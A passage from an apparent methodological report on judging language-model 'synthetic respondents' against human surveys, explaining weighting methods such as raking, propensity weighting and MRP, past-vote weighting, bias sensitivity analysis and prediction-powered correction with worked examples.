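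*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), an academic test on elections for the House of Representatives, found a lean in the other direction. The study gave its synthetic respondents biographies and memories of important events, and gave some of them recent news. It then took the language model through the mental steps that survey researchers believe people follow when answering a question, and used a statistical model to turn the answers into district and national estimates.

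The result was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Describing respondents by more than their demographic traits had moved the estimate towards the Democrats, which was the right direction according to the polls, but much too far. Respondents who received news produced a larger Democratic lead than those who did not, although the uncertainty was substantial.

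Jonaitis and colleagues compared their estimate with polls, not with the election result. Since polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, the synthetic estimate's real error was probably smaller than 10 points. If the House polling average was too low by 3.8 points, the size of the Senate polls' error, the Democrats' true lead was 12.5 points and the synthetic estimate missed it by 6.2, still more than the polls did. The synthetic estimate would be closer only if the true lead was above 13.7 points, halfway between the two estimates.

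Verasight's synthetic forecasts leaned towards Republicans, while the synthetic estimate by Jonaitis and colleagues leaned towards Democrats in the same election year. Scoring both against polls that leaned Republican would have understated Verasight's errors and overstated the error in the estimate by Jonaitis and colleagues. Model developers therefore cannot assume that a panel's errors will make all synthetic polls look better or all look worse.

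### Claims of near-human accuracy

Companies that sell synthetic respondents sometimes report much smaller errors. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins and calls this competitive with the 5 to 6 points typical of opt-in panels.

The average covers only what StatSocial calls its core surveys, on topics such as shopping, sports and health. Of the more than 40 surveys it used for validation, 48% had an error below 5 points. Pew measured opt-in samples against known figures, whereas StatSocial measured its twins largely against published surveys by organisations such as Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which have errors of their own.

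The table compares average errors in the answer shares. The last column applies the limit on how far a measured error can be from the real one, assuming a reference survey is off by 2.6 points. Known figures and election results count as exact.

| Source of the estimates | Compared with | Measured error in points | Possible real error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based panels | Known figures | 2.6 | 2.6 |
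| Opt-in samples | Known figures | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Polling averages for the Senate | Election results | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Verasight's synthetic forecasts | Election results | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Pew's digital twins | A probability-based panel | 12 | 9.4 to 14.6 |
| StatSocial's digital twins | Published surveys | 3.3 | 0.7 to 5.9 |

The rows cover different questions, so their errors can't be ranked against each other. For instance, Verasight's forecasts had smaller errors than the opt-in samples, but opt-in samples also do well on vote choice. The Senate figures are also root-mean-square errors, which are never smaller than the average absolute error for the same data.

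If StatSocial's reference surveys are off by 2.6 points, its results do not support its claim. With a measured difference of 3.3 points, its twins could be better than a good human panel or slightly worse than the average opt-in sample. To support the claim, the company would have to test both its twins and a human panel on the same questions, for which the true figures are known.

Pew's finding that the twins were very inaccurate holds even allowing for error in the panel. The twins could have been as accurate as an average opt-in sample only if the panel was off by at least 6.2 points on average, more than twice the usual error for panels of its kind. The evidence for the largest errors about groups is stronger still, because panel error could account for them only if the panel was wrong by dozens of points about what Republicans or Hispanic adults think.

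Smaller errors about groups are harder to judge. StatSocial cites work by Verasight in which models given only people's demographic traits were off by 8 to 10 points on average for subgroups, and by up to 30 for small ones. One Verasight test compared several models with 1,500 adults from its own panel. A sample of that size would include about 180 Black adults if it matched the population, and the margin of error for 180 people is about 7 points before accounting for selection bias. An 8-point gap in a group that size might therefore come from the survey rather than the model, although a 30-point gap would clearly be a model error.

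Rankings of models with similar scores are the claims most vulnerable to survey error. The synthetic Senate forecasts and the polls were one point apart in the table's units. If two models scored against a survey were also one point apart, their order would be guaranteed only if the survey was off by less than half a point, and none of the human samples in the table was that accurate.

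## What can weighting correct, and what can it not?

Pollsters can often bring a panel closer to the public by weighting it. This works well when the sample has the wrong mix of groups but the respondents from each group answer much as the rest of that group would, and badly when they don't.

### A panel with too many Democrats

Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans. A policy has the support of 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, so overall support is 50%. An online panel is 65% Democrats and 35% Republicans. Its Democrats are typical, but its Republicans are more moderate than most, and 30% of them support the policy. The unweighted estimate is

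0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 30% = 62.5%

The most direct correction is post-stratification. The pollster divides the sample into groups, looks up how large each group is in the population, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Each Democrat now counts as 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 of a person and each Republican as 0.50/0.35 = 1.43. The estimate becomes

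0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 30% = 55%

Weighting by party removes 7.5 of the 12.5 points of error. The remaining 5 points come from selection on the answer, meaning that people in the same party are more likely to respond if they hold one opinion than if they hold the other. For these figures to hold, Republicans who support the policy must have been about 1.7 times as likely to join the panel as Republicans who oppose it. A party weight cannot correct this because it gives both groups the same weight, 1.43.

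Other information about the respondents might help. Suppose a quarter of all Republicans are graduates, but half of the panel's Republicans are. If 50% of Republican graduates support the policy and 10% of other Republicans do, support among the panel's Republicans is 30% instead of 20% entirely because the panel has too many graduates. Weighting by party and education together would then give the correct figure for overall support, 50%. But if supporters joined the panel more readily because they are less suspicious of pollsters, and nobody measured suspicion, the 5-point error would remain.

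### Raking

Post-stratification requires knowing the population share of every combination of traits and having some respondents in each combination. Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people would have no respondents in many of them.

Raking avoids this problem because it needs only the population totals for each trait. The pollster weights the sample to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as the most common weighting method in public opinion polling and the one Pew normally uses.

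In this example, a sample of 100 people should include 50 under the age of 50 and 60 without a degree, but it has only 40 of each.

| | Under 50, no degree | Under 50, degree | 50 and over, no degree | 50 and over, degree | All under 50 | All without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Round 1, after age | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Round 1, after education | 20 | 24 | 40 | 16 | 44 | 60 |
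| Round 2, after age | 22.7 | 27.3 | 35.7 | 14.3 | 50 | 58.4 |
| Round 2, after education | 23.3 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 13.8 | 49.6 | 60 |

The pollster first multiplies the number of people under 50 by 50/40 and the number of older people by 50/60. This corrects the ages but lowers the number without a degree to 37.5. The pollster then multiplies that number by 60/37.5 and the number of graduates by 40/62.5, which corrects education but leaves only 44 people under 50. After a second round of both steps, the number under 50 is 49.6, and further rounds would bring it to 50. A person's weight is the final number in their column divided by the original number. After two rounds, someone under 50 without a degree counts as 2.33 people and an older graduate as 0.46.

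Raking can match the population total for each trait and still get the sizes of combined groups wrong. If 30% of the population were under 50 and had no degree, raking would put that group at about 24%, because it preserves the sample's association between age and education. Pollsters who know the population shares of combined groups can add them as targets. Mercer and colleagues did this for every pair of demographic traits.

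### Propensity weighting

In a randomly selected sample, someone who had half the usual chance of selection gets twice the usual weight. Nobody knows people's chances of selection into an opt-in panel, but researchers can estimate them with a reference sample, a better survey that asked the same background questions.

To weight a panel against a reference sample, researchers combine the two sets of respondents and fit a statistical model that predicts which set each person came from. A panel member's weight is the estimated probability of coming from the reference sample divided by the probability of coming from the panel. Suppose each set has 1,000 people, including 300 politically interested graduates in the panel and 100 in the reference sample. For these graduates, the probability is 0.25 for the reference sample and 0.75 for the panel, so each one in the panel gets a weight of one third.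 If another group has 50 people in the panel and 150 in the reference sample, each of its panel members gets a weight of 3.

Researchers need individual records from the reference sample that include every weighting trait, but not necessarily the opinion question. No US government survey collects both detailed demographics and party affiliation. Mercer and colleagues therefore took the records of a large Census Bureau survey and used a statistical model to fill in traits such as party and religion from other surveys.

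Errors in the reference sample carry over into the weights. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov (2025) point out in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art* that the answers people would give may also affect whether they respond to a survey with a random sample.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, estimates opinion in places or groups where a survey has few respondents. Researchers fit a model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, education and state. They then use the model to predict the answer for every combination of traits in the population, and average the predictions, weighting each by the number of people with that combination.

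"Multilevel" means that the estimate for a small group combines that group's own answers with the pattern among similar people. If a survey reached two young graduates in Wyoming and both said yes, the model would estimate support among young graduates there at less than 100%.

MRP needs a detailed population table. For *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) built a US table with 117,844 rows. One row represents about 198 Black men in Alabama who are 55 to 64, have no degree and a household income of $50,000 to $75,000, and voted Republican in 2016. MRP also needs a separate model for each question, which is reasonable for an election but laborious for a benchmark with 1,498 questions, like OpinionQA.

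| Method | Population data needed |
|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The share of people in every combination of the weighting traits |
| Raking | The total for each trait |
| Propensity weighting | Individual records from a reference sample with the same traits |
| MRP | The number of people in every combination of traits, usually for each area |

### The assumption behind all four methods

All these methods assume that, within each weighting group, people who did not respond would have given the same answers, on average, as people who did. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Prosser and Mellon's version, that "respondents mirror non-respondents within weighting categories". Pfeffermann and Sverchkov find the same assumption in a long list of more advanced methods and doubt that it holds in practice.

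Even sophisticated models rely on this assumption. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) applied MRP to the Cooperative Election Study, using only respondents who had voted according to official records. Their model included age, gender, race, education, region and how each area had voted in the previous presidential election. It still understated the Republican vote share in the 436 congressional districts by an average of 16 to 18 points in both 2020 and 2024.

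That model did not use the survey's own weights, but Metrick and Wang estimated their effect in a separate analysis of 2020. In an evenly split district, Republican voters would make up 37.5% of respondents before weighting and 45.4% after. The weights reduce the error from 12.5 points to 4.6, almost the same as in the invented example.

### Which traits help most?

Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels in 2016, checking 24 questions against known figures. The average error was 8.4 points without weights. Raking on age, sex, race, education and region reduced it only to 7.7. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians lowered it to 6.3.

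The choice of method made much less difference. The best procedure, which used matching (picking the panel members who most resemble a representative set of people), still had an error of 6.0 points, only about 30% less than the unweighted error. With raking, samples of 8,000 had the same average error as samples of 2,000.

The political traits helped most on questions about political engagement, such as voting. Demographic weighting reduced the error on these from 22.3 points to 19.4, and the political traits reduced it to 10.6. The same traits made little difference on questions about family life and slightly worsened the results on personal finance. A weighting trait is useful only if it is related both to who responds and to how they answer.

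The choice of weighting traits can also change an opinion result substantially. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, was 51% after demographic weighting and 46% after adding the political traits. The true level of support is unknown, but the panels had too many Democrats, so 46% was probably closer. A benchmark's reference distribution would therefore have differed by 5 points depending on whether the weights included political traits.

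Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, tried propensity weighting on the three opt-in samples from Pew's 2021 comparison. On 12 yes/no questions, the average errors were 9.1, 9.2 and 6.5 points, slightly larger than the 8.7, 8.4 and 6.1 points with Pew's raking weights. This doesn't prove that raking is better, because Sen and Lahiri used five demographic traits while Pew's weights also included political ones. Neither set of weights helped much with adults under 30, for whom the errors were 12 to 17 points, probably in large part because of insincere answers.

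### Weighting by past votes

Official results show exactly how many people voted for each candidate in the last election, and past votes are closely related to many political opinions. According to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024*, the share of national polls weighted by past vote or party rose from a quarter in 2016 to about three quarters in 2024.

Pew Research Center has weighted its American Trends Panel by party since 2014 and added the 2024 presidential vote in June 2025. *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains the timing. States had just finished updating their records of who voted, and new research suggested that weighting by past vote improves accuracy or does no harm, whereas some earlier research had found that it could do harm. Pew's polls had also underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2024 despite the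 party weights. Pew adds that weighting works better when the same people are missing every time, and that polls have under-represented Trump's supporters in three presidential elections in a row.

The change had little effect on Pew's results. Of 184 estimates from two surveys in 2025, 182 moved by 1 point or less. For example, support for suspending asylum applications rose from 38% to 39%. Most people vote for their own party's candidate, so weighting by party had already made most of the same correction. Pew warns that results may change more in surveys that use other methods.

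Weighting helps more in election polls. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) reweighted the raw data from dozens of 2024 polls in the same way. Its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) reports that the polls overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 8.6 points before weighting, 5.5 after demographic weighting and 3.4 after also weighting by 2020 vote. The last figure covers fewer polls because some had not recorded past votes. The error in each candidate's share was about half the error in the margin.

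Pollsters who weighted by past vote had mixed results. AAPOR warns that forcing a sample to match the previous electorate can hide real change. Many 2024 voters had not voted in 2020, and they leaned Republican more than pollsters expected. A survey of all adults avoids part of this problem because pollsters do not have to predict turnout, but weighting by past vote does little to correct the mix of opinions among nonvoters.

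### When people misreport their vote

Weighting by past vote can also go wrong if people forget or misstate how they voted. YouGov compared the answers of about 17,000 panel members who reported their vote just after the 2020 election and were asked again later. Two years after the election, 98% of Biden voters and 97% of Trump voters gave the same answer. In the weeks before the 2024 election, only 77% and 74% did. Because the two groups changed by similar amounts, YouGov thinks the errors probably did not cause serious problems for weighting that year.

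Errors do more harm when they depend on people's current opinions. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him*, from early 2026, compares what members of Verasight's panel said about their 2024 vote with the answers Verasight had on file. It found that 6% of Trump voters no longer said they had voted for him. The figure was almost a quarter among those who disapproved of his performance as president and 2% among those who approved.

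Weighting by reported past vote can bias even a representative sample if some people misreport their vote. Suppose such a sample has 500 Trump voters and 500 Harris voters. Of the Trump voters, 425 approve of Trump and 75 do not, and no Harris voter approves, so his true approval is 42.5%. If 30 of the disappointed Trump voters say they voted for Harris, the sample appears to have 470 Trump voters and 530 Harris voters. The pollster then weights each group to 500, which raises Trump's estimated approval to 45.2%.

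One-off surveys have to rely on people's memory of how they voted, but panels can largely avoid this by asking each member once, soon after the election, and keeping the answer. Pew does this with most members of the American Trends Panel and checks official records to see whether they voted.

### People who are missing altogether

Weighting only changes how much each existing answer counts, so it cannot add the views of offline people if none of them responded. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov note that propensity weighting assumes everyone in the population had some chance of being in the sample. A web-only panel violates this assumption because offline people cannot join it.

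Weighting can make up for missing offline people only if the similar online people who get more weight think like them. If the 11% of people aged 65 and over who are offline are 30 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than those online, a web-only survey will overstate the age group's trust by 3.3 points, however much weight it gives to older people. Adding education or income to the weights would help only to the extent that those traits explain the gap.

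If a panel includes even a few offline respondents, such as those Pew interviews by phone, the pollster can count each of them more heavily.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more on some people than on others, which increases chance error. The statistician Leslie Kish's usual approximation for this cost is

design effect = 1 + cv²

effective sample size = number of respondents / design effect

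Here cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. If everyone has the same weight, cv is 0 and the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. This effective sample size accounts only for random error, unlike the one based on Meng's formula, which also includes bias.

In the party example, the weights of 0.77 and 1.43 give a cv² of 0.10 and a design effect of 1.10. A sample of 1,000 is then about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 910. The margin of error for an evenly split question rises from 3.1 points to 3.2, a small increase compared with the 7.5 points of bias that weighting removes.

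Weighting makes estimates less precise, and the loss grows quickly as the sample becomes more lopsided. If a group makes up 40% of the population but only 10% of the panel, its members get a weight of 4 and everyone else gets 0.67. The design effect is then 2, which halves the effective sample size.

Weighting can reduce bias but increase chance error, so whether it improves an estimate depends on the sample size. Suppose weights would remove a 2-point bias but double the sampling variance (a design effect of 2). With 10,000 respondents and an evenly split question, the root-mean-square error falls from 2.1 points to 0.7. With 100 respondents, it rises from 5.4 points to 7.1 because the added chance error outweighs the bias removed. Weighting could therefore improve a benchmark's national shares but worsen those for its smallest groups. Pollsters often trim the largest weights, which leaves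 a little bias but increases precision.

### Using a known total to correct selection on the answer

Cerina and Duch propose a way to correct for selection that depends on the answer itself, for cases where the true overall result is available from another source. They call this problem online selection. It occurs when supporters of one party are more likely to be on a platform than other people with the same age, education and other recorded traits.

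Cerina and Duch's correction adapts a method by King and Zeng and uses the odds of an answer, which are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. If people who hold an opinion are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the odds in the sample are k times the true odds in every group. Researchers can find k by dividing the sample's overall odds by the true overall odds. Cerina and Duch include the logarithm of k in the regression and leave it out when they make predictions, which has the same effect as dividing each group's odds by k.

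In the earlier invented survey about company data, people who would say they understand "Nothing" were half as likely to respond as everyone else, so k is 0.5. Weighting by age did not help, but this correction recovers the true shares.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share who say "Nothing" | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Share in the survey | 11% | 25% | 18% |
| Odds in the survey | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
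| Odds divided by 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.429 |
| Corrected share | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The researchers had to know the 30% in advance to calculate k, so the method can only show how a known total divides among groups or places. It cannot be used to estimate overall opinion.

It also assumes that selection on the answer is about equally strong in every group. That assumption fails in the party example, where the panel's Democrats were typical. The overall odds give a k of 1.67. Dividing each party's odds by k corrects the Republicans' support from 30% to about 20%, but wrongly lowers the Democrats' from 80% to 71%. The overall estimate becomes 45.5%, almost as far from the truth as the 55% from ordinary weighting.

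Cerina and Duch ran simulations in which the strength of selection varied somewhat between groups. Strong selection increased the average bias of MRP by 9.3 points compared with random sampling, and the correction reduced this increase to 1.5 points. But the corrected estimates were still overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true value 15 percentage points less often than those from random samples.

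A test on the 2020 US presidential election gave less clear results. Cerina and Duch collected posts by Twitter (now X) users and used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to infer each person's traits and vote. From 4,459 users, they estimated the margin between the parties in each state with a root-mean-square error of 6 points, close to the 5 points of the polling site FiveThirtyEight. After correction, the estimates were still biased towards the Democrats by 5 points. The model's training data also extended past the election, so information about the result may have influenced its labels.

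The study used FiveThirtyEight's national figures for the overall result, and polls in 2020 overstated the Democrats' margin. Those figures may explain part of the lean toward the Democrats, but probably not all of it, because a survey of Mechanical Turk workers corrected with the same figures showed no average lean. When the study used 30,154 X users but fewer posts from each, the lean grew to 9 points, and the 90% intervals for the margin contained the actual result in only 14% of states.

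Metrick and Wang instead calculated how to shift and stretch their 2020 district estimates to match that year's election results, then applied the same adjustment to 2024. Before correction, the estimates were 16 to 18 points too low for Republicans on average. After correction, the 2024 estimates had a root-mean-square error of 4.1 points and were still 1.6 points too low for Republicans on average, because the survey's bias had changed between the elections.

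The direction of the bias can change too. Metrick and Wang cite a study of phone polls before the 1988 election that slightly over-represented Republican supporters. Most benchmark questions have no official total or earlier result, so neither correction is possible unless a better survey can supply the figure.

### Scoring a model with weights

When a benchmark scores predicted answer shares, its designers should weight the human answers first and then measure the model's distance from the weighted shares. In the party example, suppose one model predicts 62% support and another predicts 52%. Their predictions are 0.5 and 10.5 points from the raw panel figure of 62.5%, 7 and 3 points from the weighted figure of 55%, and 12 and 2 points from the true figure of 50%. Weighting puts the models in the right order, although both scores are still wrong.

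Test designers should publish weighted and unweighted scores side by side. If two models swap places when the scores are weighted, their ranking is too fragile to rely on. A ranking that stays the same could still be wrong, because weighting doesn't remove all of the bias.

A synthetic respondent that imitates a particular panel member should have that person's weight. Otherwise the benchmark would compare a weighted human sample with a synthetic one that still includes too many Democrats. If researchers instead drew the synthetic respondents' descriptions to match the population, the answers need no further weighting.

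To estimate a subgroup's shares, designers keep only that group's members and rescale their weights to add up to 1. Weights that balance the whole sample may still leave a subgroup unbalanced, for instance with too many graduates among the women. Designers can check each subgroup's make-up against census figures and should calculate its design effect separately. A subgroup of 200 people with a design effect of 2 gives shares only as precise as those from 100.

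Combining subgroup scores into one number also requires deciding how much each group counts. Sen and Lahiri weight every group equally, regardless of size, when they average survey errors. Weighting groups by their share of the population would better describe performance for the public, but it could hide very poor predictions for a small group.

For individual answers, the weights apply to whether each prediction was right:

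weighted accuracy = sum of the weights of people predicted correctly / sum of all weights

In the earlier example, graduates made up 60% of the panel but 40% of the population. Weighting graduates by 0.67 and others by 1.5 lowers model A's accuracy from 76% to 74%, which is its accuracy in the population. Model B stays at 75%, so it moves ahead of model A.

Weighted scores, like separate scores for each group, will still be inaccurate if panel members are easier to predict than other people in their group. A researcher who only wants to know how well a model imitates these respondents should leave the weights out.

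## How can the human reference be checked or repaired with better data?

Weighting can only change how much each existing survey answer counts. Benchmark builders need information from outside the sample to learn how much error remains or to remove more of it.

### Checks that a benchmark builder can run

The cheapest check is to add to the survey that supplies the reference distribution a few questions whose population figures are already known. For a benchmark about politics, these could include whether people voted. The benchmark's builder must leave these figures out of the quotas and weights, because a sample weighted to match turnout will match it even if the sample is wrong in other ways. One known figure is not enough, because a sample can be accurate on one question and wrong on another. Pew's opt-in samples in 2021 were accurate on the presidential vote but badly wrong about food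 stamps.

Known figures mostly concern facts, so to check opinions the builder can also put some of the benchmark's questions to a probability-based sample. Suppose 5,000 members of an opt-in panel have answered 1,000 yes/no questions, and the builder repeats a random 50 of them with 1,000 people from a probability-based panel. On an evenly split question, chance alone typically makes the two results differ by about 1.7 points, so a single question is weak evidence, and it is more useful to average over all 50. If the average squared difference is 36, chance accounts for about 3 of that, and the other 33 corresponds to a typical difference of 5.7 points between the two kinds of sample.

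The builder can also score the models on the repeated questions against both samples and see whether the models' ranking changes. However, even the better sample may still differ from the public. In the Slovenian study, both panels erred in the same direction on trust and religion, so the difference between them understated the opt-in panel's error.

A builder who cannot afford a probability-based sample can pay two opt-in vendors to ask the same questions. If their results differ by 8 points, at least one must be off by 4 points or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two vendors may attract the same kind of people, or even the same people.

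### What would another human sample score?

A builder can also split one sample at random and use one half to predict the other. This gives a human score to compare with the models' scores.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1's predictions against an annual survey of adults in and around Baltimore. They gave the model the profile and past answers of each of the 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions before the new survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. After 1,161 people had responded, the researchers ranked the questions in several ways, such as by average answer or by the gap between Black and white residents, and correlated the model's rankings with the human ones. They also split the human respondents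 in half 1,000 times and correlated the two halves.

| Ranking of the 22 questions by | One half of the people with the other half | Model with one half of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
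| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The model's scores should be compared with the human scores. Its correlation of 0.51 on employment was almost as high as the one other people from the same survey achieved. Its 0.71 on average answers is a worse result despite being higher, because the two halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly. On ideology, conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even real people could not reproduce the ranking well.

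Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so these figures understate how well two full samples would agree. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people understand abstract words, uses the standard adjustment, the Spearman–Brown formula:

full-sample correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. For employment, 0.55 becomes 0.71. A noiseless model could score higher than this adjusted figure, which *The Grounding Gap* treats as the best such a model could expect. The figure is lowered by chance errors in the second human sample, which a perfect prediction would not have. In the usual theory, a perfect prediction's correlation with the survey would be the square root of 0.71, or 0.84, though both figures are approximate for rankings. The human score is therefore a useful comparison but not a strict limit.

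The comparison should also include simple statistical methods. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models as synthetic respondents. The best scored 0.81 out of 1 on the paper's overall measure, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the people being simulated. But a statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82 without using a language model.

Like the repeated draws that Suh and colleagues used to allow for chance, split halves cannot reveal selection bias, because both halves have it. For a yes/no question,

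share in half 1 = public's share + bias + chance error 1

share in half 2 = public's share + bias + chance error 2

Subtracting one estimate from the other removes both the public's share and the bias, leaving only the chance errors. A high human score therefore shows that the reference distribution is stable, but a biased distribution can also be very stable.

### How strong would selection on the answer have to be?

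Even without a better sample, a builder can work out how strongly selection into the sample would have to depend on people's answers to overturn a result. Martinez, West and Andridge review a method for this in The Survey Statistician (2026), the newsletter of the International Association of Survey Statisticians.

Researchers predict each panel member's answer from traits whose population averages are known, such as age and party, and call this prediction the proxy. They then compare the proxy's average in the panel with its average in the population. If the panel's average is higher, the panel has too many of the kinds of people who tend to say yes.

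The remaining unknown is whether people's answers affected who joined, beyond what the traits explain. The method expresses this as a number, φ, between 0 and 1. At 0, selection depends only on the proxy, and at 1 it depends only on the answer. For answers on a numerical scale, the bias in standard deviations is

bias = d × [φ + (1 − φ)ρ] / [φρ + (1 − φ)]

where d is the gap between the panel's average proxy and the population's, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the real answers in the panel. The bias is ρd when φ is 0, d when φ is 0.5, and d/ρ when φ is 1.

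For yes/no questions, the method assumes that each person has a hidden level of support and answers yes if that level is above a threshold. Researchers shift the hidden scale and convert the result back into a percentage.

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which a panel put support at 56%, model A predicted 57% and model B predicted 51%. Suppose d is 0.08, ρ is 0.5, the panel is a tiny part of the population, and the proxy varies equally in both. A share of 56% corresponds to an average of 0.151 on the hidden scale. When φ is 0.5, subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.071, which corresponds to 52.8%.

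| φ | Estimated public support | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 49.6% | 7.4 points | 1.4 points |

The models' ranking reverses when φ reaches about 0.16. To claim that model A is better, one would have to argue that selection depended almost entirely on the known traits. That can't be checked with the panel's data, because nobody can estimate φ from the respondents alone.

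Martinez and colleagues advise using the method only when the proxy's correlation with the answer, ρ, is at least 0.3 to 0.4. If ρ were 0.2 in the example, the estimates would run from 40% to 55%, which is too wide to be much use. Many opinions are hard to predict from demographic traits, so a builder would often need to record party or ideology too.

The formula also can't detect bias when the panel matches the population on the proxy, because d is then 0 and the estimated bias is 0 for every φ, even if people's opinions strongly affected who joined. Panels that fill quotas can easily match the population in this way. Martinez and colleagues cite a German validation study by Hammon and Zinn, which found that a moderate difference in the proxy mattered even more than a very high correlation.

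The method has done fairly well when checked against known figures. West and Andridge applied it to state polls before the 2020 US presidential election, and it consistently gave higher estimates of Donald Trump's support than weighting alone. In many cases, these estimates were closer to the result.

### Are non-probability samples the future of surveys?

The same issue of The Survey Statistician has a debate on whether non-probability samples, which include opt-in panels, are the future of surveys. Changbao Wu of the University of Waterloo answers yes. He argues that random samples with severe nonresponse or incomplete lists are non-probability samples in practice, not that non-probability samples give better data. By that standard, the American Trends Panel, whose cumulative response rate is 3%, would probably count as one.

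Li-Chun Zhang of the University of Southampton and Statistics Norway argues that better statistical adjustments do not remove the advantage of random samples over opt-in panels, because any adjustment that helps an opt-in panel could also be used on a random sample with a low response rate. He accepts that both kinds of survey suffer from nonresponse and false answers, but says opt-in panels have the added problem of how people joined the panel. He cites a 2017 comparison by Dutwin and Buskirk in which carefully built opt-in samples still had a higher risk of bias than random samples with low response rates.

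Wu and Zhang disagree less than their answers suggest. Wu says that any defensible analysis of a non-probability sample needs reliable information about the population, and that a few high-quality random surveys can supply it. Zhang wants statistical agencies to check other data routinely against small random samples, which he calls audit sampling. For a benchmark, both positions lead to much the same plan, in which an opt-in panel may supply many answers cheaply but a random sample has to be used to check or correct them.

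Zhang is more convincing than Wu on whether we can do without the anchor. Wu is right that real random samples fall well short of the theory, but this only justifies trusting the anchor somewhat less, and his own proposal still needs one.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which failed with biased samples in the PRISM experiment, needs real answers from a random sample. A model predicts the answer of everyone in a large file, such as a census extract, and the people in the random sample answer the question themselves. The estimate is

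average prediction for everyone + weighted average of (real answer − prediction) in the random sample

The weights account for people's different chances of selection. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for a population average, this formula is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976. The formula's second part removes the model's average error, so even a badly biased model doesn't bias the estimate.

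Suppose 50% of the public supports a policy and a model's predictions for everyone average 62%. The table shows the effect of two different correcting samples.

| Correcting sample | Share who said yes | Average prediction for the same people | Average error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people chosen at random | 52% | 63% | −11 points | 51% |
| A biased panel | 56% | 64% | −8 points | 54% |

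The model's predictions average 63% in the random sample and 62% overall, which shows that the sample happened to include slightly too many likely supporters. The method corrects for this by lowering the estimate from 52% to 51%.

With the biased panel, the same correction removes 2 of the 6 points of error. The other 4 remain because panel members are more likely to say yes than other people with the same predicted answer. The correction assumes that the model's average error is the same for people who answered and people who did not, which is essentially the assumption behind weighting. The method failed in the PRISM experiment because this assumption did not hold.

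The model's own score is also inaccurate. Its real error is 12 points (62% minus 50%), but measured against the two corrected estimates it is 11 and 8 points, exactly the average errors in the two samples. When the reference comes from this formula, the model's score on the overall share depends entirely on who is in the correcting sample.

### How much do the predictions add?

With a good random sample, the predictions make the estimate more precise. If they explain a fraction R² of the variation in people's answers, and the file of predictions is very large, the effective sample size is approximately

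n / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.10 makes 1,000 answers about as informative as 1,110, and an R² of 0.20 makes them as informative as 1,250.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) measured how much model predictions increased the effective sample size for 37 opinion questions in the 2022 General Social Survey, using about 3.4 million records from a Census Bureau survey as the large file. For averages, conventional statistical models trained on earlier years increased it by 7.5%, and the best language model by 2.8%. In a survey of 3,544 people, these gains equal about 270 and 100 extra interviews. On health questions from another survey, the corresponding gains were 12.2% and 2.6%.

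Language models could be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. But Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not itself correct nonresponse or coverage bias in the survey.

Improvements can be much larger when the starting point is an uncorrected model. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) estimated Americans' average energy intake from a health survey and the average answers to two questions from the American Trends Panel. They corrected each estimate with the real answers of 100 people, a step they call rectification. One version gave the model's predictions full weight, while the other used a formula to set their weight from 0 (ignore the model) to 1. The table gives the error as a percentage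 of the true average, averaged over the three tasks.

| How the model produced answers | No correction | Predictions count in full | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on people's earlier answers | 35% | 7% | 2.8% |
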